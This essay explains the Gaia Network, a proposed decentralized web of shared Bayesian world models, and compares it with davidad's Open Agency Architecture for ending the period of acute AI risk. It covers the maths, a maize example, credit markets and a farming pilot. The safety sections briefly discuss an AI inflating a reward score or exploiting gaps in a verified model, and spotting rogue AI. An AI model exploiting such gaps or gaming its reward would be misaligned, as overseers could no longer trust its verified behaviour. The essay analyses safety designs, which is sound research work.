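# Rafael Kaufmann's Gaia Network: A Step-by-Step Route to the Open Agency Architecture

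## Rafael Kaufmann, Digital Gaia and the plan he builds on

Rafael Kaufmann is a mathematician and software entrepreneur who cofounded Digital Gaia, a company that develops decision software for farming and land restoration. He and Roman Leventov have proposed the Gaia Network, a decentralized web of models that people, firms and AI systems would share and use to judge what their actions are likely to cause. Each would be a world model, which predicts how some part of the world will behave, including what would follow from different actions. They propose it because AI systems may soon act on a large scale while nobody has a trusted way to work out the consequences beforehand. In *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann (2023) present the network as a gradual way to reach the aims of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a safety plan by David Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad". The Gaia Network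 is separate from the blockchain project called Gaia or GaiaNet.

Kaufmann came to AI safety from business. According to *Rafael Kaufmann Nedal*, his profile in The Org's directory of company staff, he studied mathematics to master's level at PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro, and worked as an economic consultant at FGV Projetos from 2006 to 2011. One of his projects there was a statistical model of long-run fuel prices, built with the same Bayesian methods that the Gaia Network would use. In 2010 he cofounded ResolveAí and led the team behind Brazil's first taxi app. He joined Google in 2015 and became Digital Gaia's chief technology officer in October 2021.

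According to the profile, Kaufmann worked at Google until 2022, but in a 2024 talk with Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor he said he had already left when the three published a paper together in 2021. At Google he worked on what he called organizational effectiveness, which meant getting engineers, product managers and finance staff to act more like a single intelligent entity. He began modelling that problem mathematically, which led him to the startup. By the time of the talk he had moved on to what he called "everything safety", and his examples were fleets of self-driving cars, overfished waters and the financial system. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, a February 2025 paper by Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, lists his affiliation as Primordia, a company in Cascais, Portugal. Two of his coauthors belong to Gaia Lab in Germany, which has taken up much the same project.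 Its entry on ErUM-Data-Hub, a German research network, gives its aim as a safe global communication network of world models.

### From ecology to AI safety

Leventov and Kaufmann date the design to 2018, and its first purpose was ecological. Kaufmann named the goal in his 2020 essay "Gaianomics". In an undated white paper on the system's architecture, Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team use the word for a deliberately positive-sum economy, in which people arrange their dealings so that total gains exceed total losses. They suggest that software agents could help create it, first by advising people and later by managing resources themselves.

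In Digital Gaia's first white paper, Kaufmann and his team argue that each person or firm gains from overusing soil, water and forest, but all of them lose when everyone does it. They describe nature as a principal that depends on humans as its agents, much as shareholders depend on managers. The humans have the power and the information, and nature responds too slowly to hold them to account. The team argues that land trusts and ministries cannot speak credibly for nature either, because the people who run them face the same temptations. They propose a network of artificial agents, each tied to a particular place and working for its recovery.

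The diagnosis is familiar economics, but the remedy is less certain because whoever owns and configures the software is as tempted to overuse the land as a minister would be. Letting outsiders inspect the agent's reasoning might help, and Digital Gaia's later designs emphasize this.

Digital Gaia's *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* widens the argument from ecology to civilization. "Metacrisis" is a term popularized by the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger for the combined danger from fast-growing technology and an economy geared to short-term growth. He expects either chaotic breakdown or authoritarian control. Digital Gaia proposes to avoid both with AI assistants that help farms, towns and firms with their own decisions and learn from one another as they go. The essay treats AI mainly as a solution. It counts today's AI systems among the products of the destructive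 race, but the danger of an AI that escapes human control has no real part in the argument. That danger became central only when Kaufmann and Leventov took up davidad's plan.

### Beliefs, surprise and action

All these versions use Bayesian inference, which can be illustrated with a houseplant. The leaves are drooping, and the owner wonders whether the soil is dry. She watered it a few days ago, so before looking at the leaves she would have put the chance of dry soil at 30 per cent. This is her prior, her probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the new data. She also knows that the plant droops 80 per cent of the time when the soil is dry and 20 per cent of the time when it is moist, perhaps from heat. The probability of dry soil with drooping leaves is therefore 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8), and that of moist soil with drooping leaves is 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2), which makes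 38 per cent in total. Her posterior, the probability of dry soil after the data, is 24/38, or about 63 per cent, and she will use it as her prior when she checks the plant tomorrow.

With two possibilities the sum takes a minute. With thousands of interacting unknowns, nobody can compute the exact posterior, so statisticians choose a simpler distribution and adjust it until it comes close. Free energy is the quantity they minimize in doing so. It measures how badly a model's beliefs fit its data and prior assumptions, and lower is better. In the form that Walters and colleagues use,

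$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x,o)] = D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x|o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state (the soil), $o$ the observation (the leaves), $p$ the model and $q$ the belief currently held. The term $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief lies from the true posterior, and it reaches zero when the two match. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation under the model, and no change of belief can reduce it.

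If the plant's owner ignores the leaves and keeps her estimate at 30 per cent, her free energy is 1.194. If she raises it to 63 per cent, her free energy drops to 0.968, which equals the surprise of seeing a drooping plant. The difference, 0.226, measures how much seeing the leaves improved her model. The Gaia Network would use this drop, called free energy reduction, as the unit of credit for useful information.

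Active inference is a theory in which agents perceive and act to reduce free energy. The owner can do this by revising her belief about the soil or by watering the plant. An active inference agent chooses between plans by estimating the free energy it expects under each one. The usual formula rewards observations that the agent prefers and observations that would teach it something, so watering the plant scores on preference, while pushing a finger into the soil scores on information. The agent's preferences enter the calculation as a separate probability distribution, so an outcome the agent wants is represented as one it expects.

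The theory gives the designer more freedom than this suggests. Walters and colleagues give a second formula, also derived from free energy, in which the information term has the opposite sign. An agent using it avoids uncertain futures, whereas an agent using the first formula explores them. The designer therefore has to choose whether an active inference agent will be curious or cautious, and defend that choice.

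### Two agents on a ring

The theory appealed to Kaufmann partly because it is claimed to apply at every scale, so that a group of agents can count as an agent too. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, tried this out in a small simulation of two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had a private target and a shared one, which were equally desirable. Neither agent knew its own position. At each step an agent received a one-bit chemical signal, more likely in some parts of the ring than in others, and could stay put or move one cell. One agent was strong, with the maximum perceptiveness of 0.99, and the other was weak, at 0.05.

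The researchers then switched two abilities on and off. "Theory of mind" let the weak agent infer its own position from its partner's movements. "Goal alignment" made both agents drop their private targets and pursue only the shared one. The team ran each of the four combinations 180 times from random starting points. To score the collective, they imagined many copies of the pair, each in a separate world, and measured how far the agents' final positions differed from a bell curve centred on the food.

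With neither ability, the strong agent found a target sooner than the weak one, and neither favoured the shared target. Theory of mind alone made the weak agent faster but did not appear to help the collective, because the agents still went for private and shared targets about equally often. Goal alignment alone clearly lowered the collective's free energy, though the weak agent did worse than it had with theory of mind. The weak agent and the collective improved together only with both abilities. In one 200-step run with both, the strong agent had worked out its position by about step 50, while the weak one wandered until about step 150, when it began to make sense of its partner's behaviour.

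The goal alignment result is less impressive than it looks. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the shared target as the system's goal, so removing the private targets was almost certain to improve the system's score. In the abstract, they describe alignment as emerging from the agents' own dynamics, but in the simulation they set it by hand, which they concede "may seem quite artificial".

The finding about theory of mind matters more for a network of shared models. An agent that relies too heavily on its partner can get stuck on the partner's mistakes, which the paper compares to the blind leading the blind. An intermediate level of trust works best, and the right level depends on how well the agent can see for itself.

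This ring is still very far from a working network. The agents saw each other's positions and movements without error and knew each other's desires. None of them could lie, and no pair ever exchanged anything with another pair. In the 2024 talk, Kaufmann called the modelling "pretty outdated" and the paper exploratory, but said he thought its results still held.

### The Open Agency Architecture

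Davidad's plan starts from a question, which Leventov and Kaufmann quote, about how to build an AI system that would help "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own that would be worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Leventov and Kaufmann read the plan as ending this period by monitoring computing power to limit the spread of general-purpose AI agents.

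This is narrower than the usual aim of alignment research. Davidad does not ask for an AI that shares all human values, or for one that optimizes whatever its operators specify. He accepts that either could be a useful subproblem. But he expects to have little time and plans for something close to the worst case, and he thinks that under those conditions, probably neither is on the critical path.

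The plan has four steps. First, AI systems a little short of human-level generality help people build a detailed, formal model of the world. Developers then use the model to train a policy for a limited task, where a policy is a rule that determines what an AI does in each situation. Next, they verify the policy by proving that, within the model, it respects people's coarse preferences and avoids catastrophe. The policy is allowed to act in the real world only after this verification. The coarseness matters because a rough description of the outcomes people want to rule out is much easier to write than a full account of what they value. The preferences also concern states of the world, such as whether a population survives, rather than a reward score that an AI might learn to inflate.

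The first step takes most of the labour. Davidad assigns it to AI services he calls modelers, which would draw on human ideas to propose descriptions of real data and gradually extend the formal model. Some modelers would instead search for sequences of events that the model permits but that people would find very surprising. Each one they find is a possible flaw in the model, which people can fix before any policy exploits it.

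Davidad wants proof because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. A policy can pass every test and still fail in an untried situation, and with a sufficiently powerful system, one failure might leave no chance to correct it. A proof covers every situation the model can represent. Davidad also wants the model to account for what is unknown, so he turns to infra-Bayesianism, an extension of Bayesian reasoning that works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case among them. Suppose the plant's owner knows only that dry soil makes the leaves droop between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Her posterior for dry soil then lies anywhere from 52 to 66 per cent, and a cautious owner picks the action whose worst result across that range is least bad.

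None of this protects against an error in the model. If the model omits a way for things to go wrong, the proof omits it too, and a formal certificate may make people less inclined to look for it. Ranges of probabilities help where the modelers know what they are unsure about. The search for surprising sequences is meant to find gaps they have not noticed, but it can only examine what the model can express. So the guarantee depends on the choice of what goes into the model, which is the least formal part of the work.

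By early 2024 the plan had moved from forum posts to a public research programme, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the LessWrong wiki entry *Open Agency Architecture*, last edited that April, Lakin, Leventov and niplav refer readers to davidad's thesis for the programme as the current statement of the plan. They name Atlas Computing as the organization intended to house OAA, and credit the proposal to davidad, Eric Drexler and others. They describe the Gaia Network as related to OAA but not directly descended from it, which is consistent with the 2018 date that Leventov and Kaufmann give for their design.

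Related proposals are now called "Guaranteed Safe AI". In a 2025 paper, Kaufmann and Walters distance themselves somewhat from these proposals, saying that such theories depend on enormous amounts of data or on world models of arbitrary complexity. Kaufmann's objection in 2023 was more practical. He and Leventov agreed with davidad about the goal and most of the hard problems, but they thought OAA was still a set of "idealised formal desiderata", with no engineering design and no account of why scientists and companies would contribute what they know to the model.

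## How the Gaia Network would work

Leventov and Kaufmann compare their alternative, the Gaia Network, to the Web. It has causal, probabilistic models instead of web pages, and the links between them show that one model contains another, generalizes it or exchanges information with it. Each model has a target, much as a web page has a topic. The target can be as concrete as one square of farmland or as abstract as all farms.

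A program called a Gaia agent holds each model. Its context is the machine-readable statement of what the model is about and how it connects to the world. For a field, this might list soil sensors, a satellite feed and irrigation valves, and match each to a variable in the model. Some agents would only give advice, while others would act. One of the paper's examples is an energy agent that decides when to store power and when to use it, based on prices, weather and expected demand. OAA separates building the world model from acting on it, but a Gaia agent does both for its own target.

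The network would host rival models of the same target, whereas Wikipedia has one article on each topic. Users would choose the model that predicts best for them. This works well for next week's power demand but less well for soil carbon, where a user may wait decades to find out which model was right.

The Gaia Protocol would be a set of rules for exchanging models, much as HTTP is a set of rules for exchanging web pages. Agents would use it to publish and find models, update shared ones and ask about a plan's likely results. HTTP accepts any content, but the Gaia Protocol would require at least that every agent have a context and a model compatible with approximate Bayesian or infra-Bayesian inference. This compatibility would let others interpret the model as a coherent set of claims about the world. A coherent model can still be wrong, so the network would rely on later data and judgements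 of trust to expose bad models.

Digital Gaia's white paper on the architecture describes an engine for running such agents. Kaufmann and his team based it on NumPyro, a Python library that does the inference for models scientists write as short programs. An agent, which they call an "Ent", assembles its model from published components called skills. It estimates how likely each skill is to be relevant and how the skills probably fit together, and revises these estimates as data arrive. After each round, the engine saves the model, its settings and the resulting beliefs in a signed database that allows additions but no changes. Outsiders could audit a random sample of the calculations. Where feasible, they could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Either check would catch an agent that misreports its calculations,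 but wouldn't show whether the data were invented.

### A maize study joins the network

Kaufmann's illustrated primer of January 2024 follows an imaginary plant geneticist who has developed a new strain of maize and wants to publish her results. Her data cover four fields over two seasons, with no units given:

| Field | Strain | Soil | Yield 2023 | Yield 2024 | Rainfall 2023 | Rainfall 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
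| Martha's Meadow | control | good | 20 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ada's Acres | control | bad | 15 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Peter's Patch | experimental | good | 35 | 41 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lee's Lot | experimental | bad | 33 | 34 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The new strain averages 35.75 and the control strain 16.25, a gain of 19.5. The gain is about the same on good and bad soil. But no field grew both strains, so some of the gain may be due to differences between Peter's and Lee's land rather than the maize.

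Her model has several levels. A field's yield in one season depends on the soil, the rainfall and the strain's average yield, and the new strain's average depends on how much the gene-editing technique tends to raise yields. Each of these quantities needs a prior. For the gain she is testing, the usual choice is a flat prior that rules out only absurd values, because assuming a large gain would be circular. For everything else, she would rather use what other people have found. Today that means copying numbers out of papers by hand, and a real model may need thousands of them.

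On the network, she would add a few lines of code linking her parameters to their entries in the Gaia Ontology, a shared catalogue of definitions, and leave the model itself unchanged. When she runs it, the engine fetches a distribution for each linked parameter that pools the posteriors of the published studies, and uses it as her prior. In effect, she gets an up-to-date meta-analysis with every run. She can switch off the link for the yield gain to see what her own data show.

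The primer's own code shows how easily such a link can go wrong. It defines the yield gain as an absolute amount, added to the control strain's average, but links it to a catalogue entry for percentage improvement. In the geneticist's data the absolute gain is 19.5 and the percentage gain is 120, so pooling the two would give a meaningless result. Kaufmann proposes "lens models" to translate between studies that define things differently and account for any meaning lost, but someone still has to notice that a translation is needed.

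She publishes the study by committing it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The network passes her posteriors for the linked parameters to other studies and to higher-level models, such as a forecast of global food security, but her field records stay with her. Statisticians already have methods for this kind of sharing. *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data* describes one that combines results from separate medical centres when privacy rules or logistics prevent them from pooling patient records. A posterior can still reveal private information, because anyone who also knows the prior can often work out what the data added. If the data came from a single farm, that may be what the farmer wanted to keep private.

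Each study has an update chain, an append-only record of its successive posteriors. These chains can differ, whereas a blockchain is designed to make all its participants agree on one history. One reason is that every node, meaning every study or agent on the network, chooses how much weight to give other people's work. A simple node might weight a study by how much credit others have given it. A more careful one might look for fraud in the pattern of who vouches for whom, or examine the publisher's credentials, the code and any outside checks of the data. Two geneticists could therefore request the same pooled distribution on the same day and get different answers. Kaufmann expects the nodes to converge on shared ways of weighting as they learn which studies are reliable.

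### Pooling two studies

The primer calls the pooled distribution a "sort of weighted average" and leaves the exact formula open. A standard choice is to weight each study by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. As an illustration, suppose study A puts the yield gain at 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and study B puts it at 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Then

$$\mu = \frac{20/4^2 + 10/2^2}{1/4^2 + 1/2^2} = 12, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/4^2 + 1/2^2}} \approx 1.8$$

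The result lies closer to B's estimate because B is four times as precise. Both studies now have the same estimate with the same uncertainty, but the exchange improved A's more because A's estimate was less certain to begin with. A's uncertainty has fallen by ln(4/1.79), or about 0.8 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and B's by ln(2/1.79), or about 0.1 nats.

These figures count only the reduction in uncertainty. A's estimate also moved from 20 to 12, and the free energy calculation used for the houseplant would count that shift too, giving A a gain of about 11.2 nats and B about 0.6. The primer uses uncertainty reduction and free energy reduction interchangeably. A working protocol would need to specify one, because the choice greatly changes how credit is assigned.

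Precision weighting also assumes that both studies measured the same true gain, which is doubtful when their estimates are 10 apart. The white paper's answer is partial pooling, which allows for real differences between studies. NumPyro's *Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Regression*, a tutorial on patients with declining lung function, places it between two extremes: fitting one curve to everybody, and fitting each patient an unrelated curve. In the form that NumPyro uses for an example about eight schools,

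$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau), \qquad y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true effect at site $i$, $y_i$ the estimate of it, $\sigma_i$ the standard error, $\mu$ the average effect and $\tau$ the spread between sites. Suppose the true gain varies between sites with a standard deviation of 5. With a flat prior on the average, the pooled estimate becomes 14.1 with a standard deviation of 4.1, far less certain than before. A's own gain comes out at 17.7 and B's at 10.6. Each study has learned something from the other without giving up its own result.

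### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling posteriors becomes risky once studies take their priors from the pool. Suppose a third study, C, starts from the pooled estimate of 12 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and its own data turn out to be uninformative, so its posterior is the same as its prior. C has added no information, but if the network now combines A, B and C by precision, the standard deviation drops to 1.3 because the evidence from A and B is counted twice.

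Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, simulated this double counting with active inference agents searching for an object on a small map. In one run, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was in one of two places. They could exchange posteriors but could not gather new evidence about where it was, yet each grew steadily more confident. In another run, four agents began with a strong, false belief about one location. All of them eventually went there but could not rule it out, because what they heard from the others outweighed what they saw. Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observation implied, leaving out their prior beliefs. Over all starting positions, however, agents found the object about equally often with either way of sharing, and both ways did better than not communicating.

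In principle, the repair is to count the shared prior once and add only the new evidence from each source. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) do this for robots in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*. Under their assumptions, this gives exactly the posterior that a central computer would reach with all the data, and the result is still valid when some messages arrive late or never. The Gaia Network could do something similar by publishing what each study adds instead of its whole posterior. The geneticist's option to switch off a link already isolates what a study adds for one parameter. But the proof assumes that the robots start from a common prior and use the same mathematical family of beliefs. Modellers on the network could choose their own structures and weights, so the exact result would not carry over without further work.

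### Credit and prices

The primer also proposes assigning credit based on the flow of information. Each node calculates the FER that a contribution brings to its own model and credits the contributor with that amount. Kaufmann imagines an analyst at a charitable foundation who has to award a prize for the most useful research. She rescales the credit so that fields with different modelling habits are comparable, then adds up what each study has earned across the network instead of counting citations. Other models would predict where new research is likely to earn the most credit, to guide funders and scientists.

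That guidance could send everyone to the same place. Wu and colleagues found that robots in a team with the same beliefs all rated the same unexplored spot as the most informative, and correcting the way they combined their beliefs afterwards made no difference. It helped to have the robots commit to plans one at a time, each accounting for what the earlier ones expected to learn. Funders on the Gaia Network would need to coordinate in some similar way.

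Credit also depends on the order information arrives in. In the earlier example, B's result reduced A's uncertainty by 0.8 nats. If an equally precise study, D, reached A next, it would get credit for only 0.3, because B had already supplied much of the same knowledge. The white paper suggests scoring contributions with Shapley values, which average a contributor's effect over every possible order. B and D would then get 0.55 each. This is fairer, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of contributors, so a large network would have to estimate the values.

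The Gaia Consortium, the group of organizations and individuals working on the project, has sketched a simpler scheme based on order of arrival. Every node would keep a private ledger of what each piece of information was worth when it arrived, including how much it improved the node's chances of achieving its goals. Some entries would be negative, for example when an unusual data point made a model less certain. From these records, a node would estimate its willingness to pay, the most it would offer a given source for one more piece of data.

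The source would set a minimum price, perhaps to cover its data and computing costs, or zero if it wanted to share freely. If the two agreed, the buyer would credit the seller on a public ledger in a unit called FERN. If A and B foresaw the uncertainty reductions in the example and each asked 0.3 for its result, A would buy from B, but B would not buy from A. A seller of poor data might succeed at first, but its buyers would learn to distrust it and offer less.

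The consortium calls this market a knowledge economy and expects it to favour general models. A model that works only for Alice's farm in Wisconsin has no obvious buyers. If Alice's software separates facts about maize everywhere from facts about her own land, a farm in New Zealand can use the general part and send back what it learns. Agreement on those general parts might emerge slowly, so the consortium also proposes "science hubs", which would offer free reference models and pool the results.

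While the consortium was working out the scheme, Leventov wrote that he was quite sure that exchanging FERN would not by itself produce good credit assignment and learning, and that each domain would still need complicated engineering. One difficulty is that when updates travel through a large web of models from several directions at once, a node may be unable to identify which update caused an improvement. In their first post, Leventov and Kaufmann list as a related open question whether passing messages between neighbouring agents is enough to assign credit well, or whether the network needs a richer mechanism.

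### A farm and a food company

Most demand for the network's knowledge would come from decision engines, software that queries it to compare the likely results of different actions. In the primer, the manager of Ada's Acres, now a 30,000-hectare operation in the American Midwest, is planning the next planting. Demand for her crops is high, but her soil is getting poorer, weeds are resisting her herbicides, the weather is less predictable, and her suppliers all have something to sell her. She wonders whether to try regenerative farming, which aims to restore the soil.

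The farmer's software holds a model of her land that draws on published experiments and the experience of other farms in the network. She can use it to compare combinations of seeds, products and practices by their expected yield and chance of crop failure next season. It also estimates how each combination would affect the soil and herbicide resistance in later years.

This would be more useful than a supplier's brochure, but data from other farms can be biased. Farmers who switch to regenerative methods may have better land or more money than those who do not, and a model that ignores this will attribute the effects of those advantages to the method. Adding more farms would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. The network's models are supposed to be causal for this reason, but somebody still has to specify the right causes in them.

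Kaufmann's second example is the head of Acme Foods, who wants to protect the company from shortages and has a long list of possible investments in precision farming, genomics and regenerative agriculture. Acme's suppliers are on the network and give the company limited access to their models. Acme's decision engine runs each mix of investments through these models under different assumptions about climate and pests. It returns a Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. Acme might find that it can get more protection against drought only by accepting a lower return.

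Acme still chooses a point along that frontier. Kaufmann also wants the engine to help design contracts that share the gains with the suppliers. This is harder, because a supplier that expects its answers to affect its contract has a reason to slant them.

### Trust, exchange rates and neural networks

The authors describe agents, contexts, publishing and pooling in some detail, but they put off much of what would make the network safe to rely on. When a reader asked how they would deal with bad actors, they replied in the comments on *Gaia Network* that trust modelling and collusion detection still needed specific mechanisms, which they thought were feasible but called "still a research bet". Without such mechanisms, people could manipulate the credit system. Somebody could set up a fake study that reports almost no knowledge of maize, with a standard deviation of 400. On receiving B's result,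 it would report a reduction of 5.3 nats, more than six times what A gained. A few dozen such studies could make B look like the most important work in agronomy, and any node that weighted research by its credit would give B too much weight.

Pricing is also unfinished. In their first post, Leventov and Kaufmann say that automatic trading raises unresolved questions of fungibility, meaning whether credit from one source can be exchanged one-for-one with credit from another. For example, a nat of knowledge about rainfall may be worth much more or less to a farmer than a nat about crop disease. The primer mentions "local exchange rates" between such values but leaves the method for setting them to later work.

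The primer covers only models whose parameters have names and meanings, and postpones neural networks to a future article. The white paper allows an agent to include a neural network, and its engine could run one. But sharing what the network learns would be difficult, because a weight usually has no meaning that a catalogue could define, so it can't be matched with anything in another study. Neural networks may still build much of the system. Walters and colleagues write that the Gaia Protocol depends on large language models to help construct models suited to each context.

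## Can it be built step by step?

Leventov and Kaufmann think a network with this many gaps can still get started, because its early parts would be useful before the rest exists. In *Gaia Network*, they describe what they consider the only known recipe for building a global system, which is to design a small set of parts that others can combine and extend, make them attractive to use, and rely on competition and standards for quality. Their examples include evolution, science and the Web. A farm would join the Gaia Network for better planting advice, and a food company for a steadier supply. AI safety would then draw on models that people had built for their own reasons, so the primer calls it a "fringe benefit".

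The Web supports only part of this. Ordinary incentives spread it and the internet around the world, but both began with public money. Tim Berners-Lee designed the Web at CERN, the publicly funded physics laboratory near Geneva, and the internet it ran on had begun as a US defence project.

### Two ways to arrange the work

OAA divides the work among separate components. Some store versions of the causal models and of people's preferences, some estimate the current state of the world, and others hold the policies for particular tasks. A Gaia agent would do all these jobs for its own target, and some of the modelers' work too.

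Leventov and Kaufmann expect this arrangement to be easier to build and understand, and to expose mistakes sooner. If a field's agent overestimates the effect of a fertilizer, the next harvest will show it, and the farmer will lose money until somebody fixes the model. They call this "epistemic skin in the game". They think it would make a model's errors harder for an AI system to exploit, and make people less likely to mistake the model for the world.

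An agent that learns from the results of its actions has to be allowed some failures. That is reasonable for decisions about fertilizer, because harvests come every year, but the catastrophes that davidad wants to prevent may happen only once. OAA separates modelling from action so that verification can take place between them.

Leventov and Kaufmann's harder questions for OAA are political. They ask who would train and deploy its policies, and what legal standing those policies would have. They also ask whether the policies would stop at some level and leave the rest to ordinary businesses, or whether OAA implies a planned economy "all the way down". They think OAA would need new institutions, which bring their own risks, and they doubt that a scientific collaboration like CERN could grow a thousandfold without breaking down.

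*Gaia Network: A Step-by-Step Route to the Open Agency Architecture* argues that the network could fit into the existing economy. A financial regulator can already order banks to change how they model risk, and a competition authority can break up a company. In this proposal, decision engines would work in much the same way, by changing the models that firms rely on. Gaia agents would then influence the people who make everyday decisions.

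That is an advantage while the agents only give advice. Once they manage money or land, the legal questions return, and the Gaia Consortium has left many of them open for its own design. The open questions include whether an agent can own property, who is responsible when it acts for a group, who may shut it down and whether its profits are taxed.

The two plans also differ in how much they formalize at the start. OAA needs a formal model before any policy can act. Leventov and Kaufmann would begin with approximate Bayesian models and switch to infra-Bayesian ones when the tools are ready. They say that "in the limit" the network could become as strict as OAA, given the necessary mathematics and political support. Kaufmann seems less committed to that goal. In discussions within the consortium, he called infra-Bayesianism a red herring and argued that ordinary Bayesian methods are enough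 if the models properly account for their context.

Adding rigour later can be very hard. The original email protocol had no reliable way to check who sent a message, and engineers have spent decades adding partial fixes. A network of independently built models might need at least as much repair before anyone could prove anything about the network as a whole.

### What a market might leave out

The best argument for a designed, top-down effort is that nobody may want to buy the models needed for safety. Suppose a company runs an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, so a model that would catch the fault is well worth $20 million a year. But if the company is worth $5 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year and it won't buy the model. The potential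 victims could buy it together, but each would rather let the others pay.

A regulator could require the company to buy it. But Kaufmann and his team warn in Digital Gaia's first white paper that people who profit from overusing nature have strong reasons to capture regulators and neutralize leaders who stand in the way. A company with a profitable but dangerous AI system would have the same reasons.

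Timing is another problem. Leventov and Kaufmann expect separate groups of models to develop in different industries and regions, then link together once exchanging information becomes worth the expense. They are encouraged by the startups already working on parts of this. But profit would determine the order of growth, so the links that matter most for safety might come last.

A central programme also has weaknesses, because its planners have to guess which models will matter and need knowledge from firms that have little reason to share it. A half-built Gaia Network could still help farmers, while an OAA at that stage would have no verified policies to offer. Leventov and Kaufmann also point out that agencies, companies and think tanks now analyse risks separately and exchange very little, so even an imperfect network could be an improvement.

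The two approaches could be combined. Governments could pay for the safety models that nobody will buy and publish them on the network for free, since the consortium's scheme lets a source set its price at zero. This would mean dropping the claim that ordinary incentives are enough, but most of the design would remain.

### What would the network add?

In the comments on the 2023 post, a LessWrong reader named Steven asked for concrete examples of Gaia agents. The reply listed agents that would recommend reading, plan a person's spending, choose investments or manage a building's energy. Steven observed that people could already build all of these without the Gaia Network, and asked what would be different with it.

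Leventov conceded that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage to anyone who joined. He therefore wanted a more bottom-up start than the post suggests, with startups building separate applications and no shared protocol. Once these had grown and could see the value of exchanging information, they would have a reason to agree on a protocol. He described the Gaia research agenda as "still top-down-ish", though milder than OAA.

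Leventov wanted a protocol eventually because it would save companies from negotiating a separate arrangement for each exchange of data, and would bring more of the economy into a system where rogue AI would be easier to spot. He also wanted some top-down work to go on in parallel, because general AI might arrive soon, and the two efforts to join up later. He and davidad therefore disagree largely about emphasis.

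A protocol designed too early may fit nobody's needs, but waiting makes it harder to get companies to adopt one. By the time these startups are large, each will have its own data formats and be used to working without a protocol, and may see its data as an advantage over competitors.

Steven then asked for a story about a specific person facing a specific cost that the network would remove. He had tried to read all the linked material and could not think of a single example. Leventov offered a startup with a nutrition app that wants to sell anonymized data to hedge funds. The startup has to negotiate with each fund separately and has no good way to set a price, whereas the network would find buyers and pay a fair price. Leventov admitted that this sounded just like Numerai Signals, an existing service for stock-market data, but said the Gaia Network would be more general because food companies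 and public health agencies could buy the same data. Even so, the example shows that a specialized marketplace can remove much of the cost without a universal protocol.

Kaufmann had a better example from his own business. People who restore land can sell carbon credits, but buyers want evidence that the carbon is there. Digital Gaia's *A Web3 native AI brain for the regenerative economy* explains that a small project can either pay a lot for certification by methods it cannot inspect, or go without and lose access to most funding. Kaufmann told Steven that rival "climate AI" products do not solve this because they are closed. A farmer can't find out why the software assumed a certain amount of soil carbon, or why it recommended soybeans and alfalfa over maize.

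Shared models could be worth money to projects that sell carbon credits. Digital Gaia's *Impact Certificates*, a funding request on the forum of the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, proposes credits with a stated level of certainty, such as a 99.99 per cent chance that a project removed one tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a project's posterior for the carbon dioxide it removed is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 15. At 99.99 per cent certainty, the project could sell credits for only 44 tonnes. If results from similar projects reduced the standard deviation to 5, it could sell credits for 81 tonnes.

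This is the kind of cost Steven asked about, and a network could plausibly reduce it. But the gain depends on buyers accepting the model's estimate. If they mainly want a familiar certifier's name, a more transparent calculation may not raise the price.

### The Fangorn pilot

Digital Gaia tested part of the idea in the first half of 2023 with Fangorn, its prototype for farming and land restoration. The most prominent partner was Savimbo, which manages several community-led farming projects in Colombia. Savimbo describes itself as a social enterprise by and for Indigenous peoples and local communities. It sells crops, ecotourism, and carbon, biodiversity, tree and water credits.

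The team gathered knowledge from experts, published research and field reports, and used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn it into a hierarchical model written in a NumPyro-based language. Each Fangorn node was a Gaia agent for one piece of land. It selected the parts of the model and the data that suited its site, estimated the unknown quantities and predicted how the land would change. It also recommended ways to improve the land's health if the model supported it.

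The data came from the projects' own reports and public satellite images. Nodes then shared their estimates of the state of their land and their model parameters through connections that followed the levels of the larger model. Information about a crop at one site could therefore improve the estimate for another. Investors, donors and credit buyers would receive a versioned assessment, verifiable by software, of each project's past and expected performance.

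Kaufmann told Steven how he expected the system to spread. The first farmers would benefit immediately from a model based on published knowledge. As more joined, their results would make the shared estimates more accurate and easier to check. The remaining uncertainties would give scientists a reason to run experiments, and neighbouring industries would start to reuse the models. Greenhouses, for example, need models of energy use as well as crops, and the energy models would also interest manufacturers. Kaufmann said the pilot had validated the first two steps, and had gone so well that its users kept calling to ask for a production version.

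Those calls suggest that people wanted the software, but they are much weaker evidence that connecting the nodes improved it. Kaufmann and Leventov give no figures for the number of sites, the accuracy of the predictions or the money that projects raised, and the favourable account comes from the team that built the prototype. A fairly simple test would be to run the same sites with sharing switched off and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the farm application that users liked didn't need the network.

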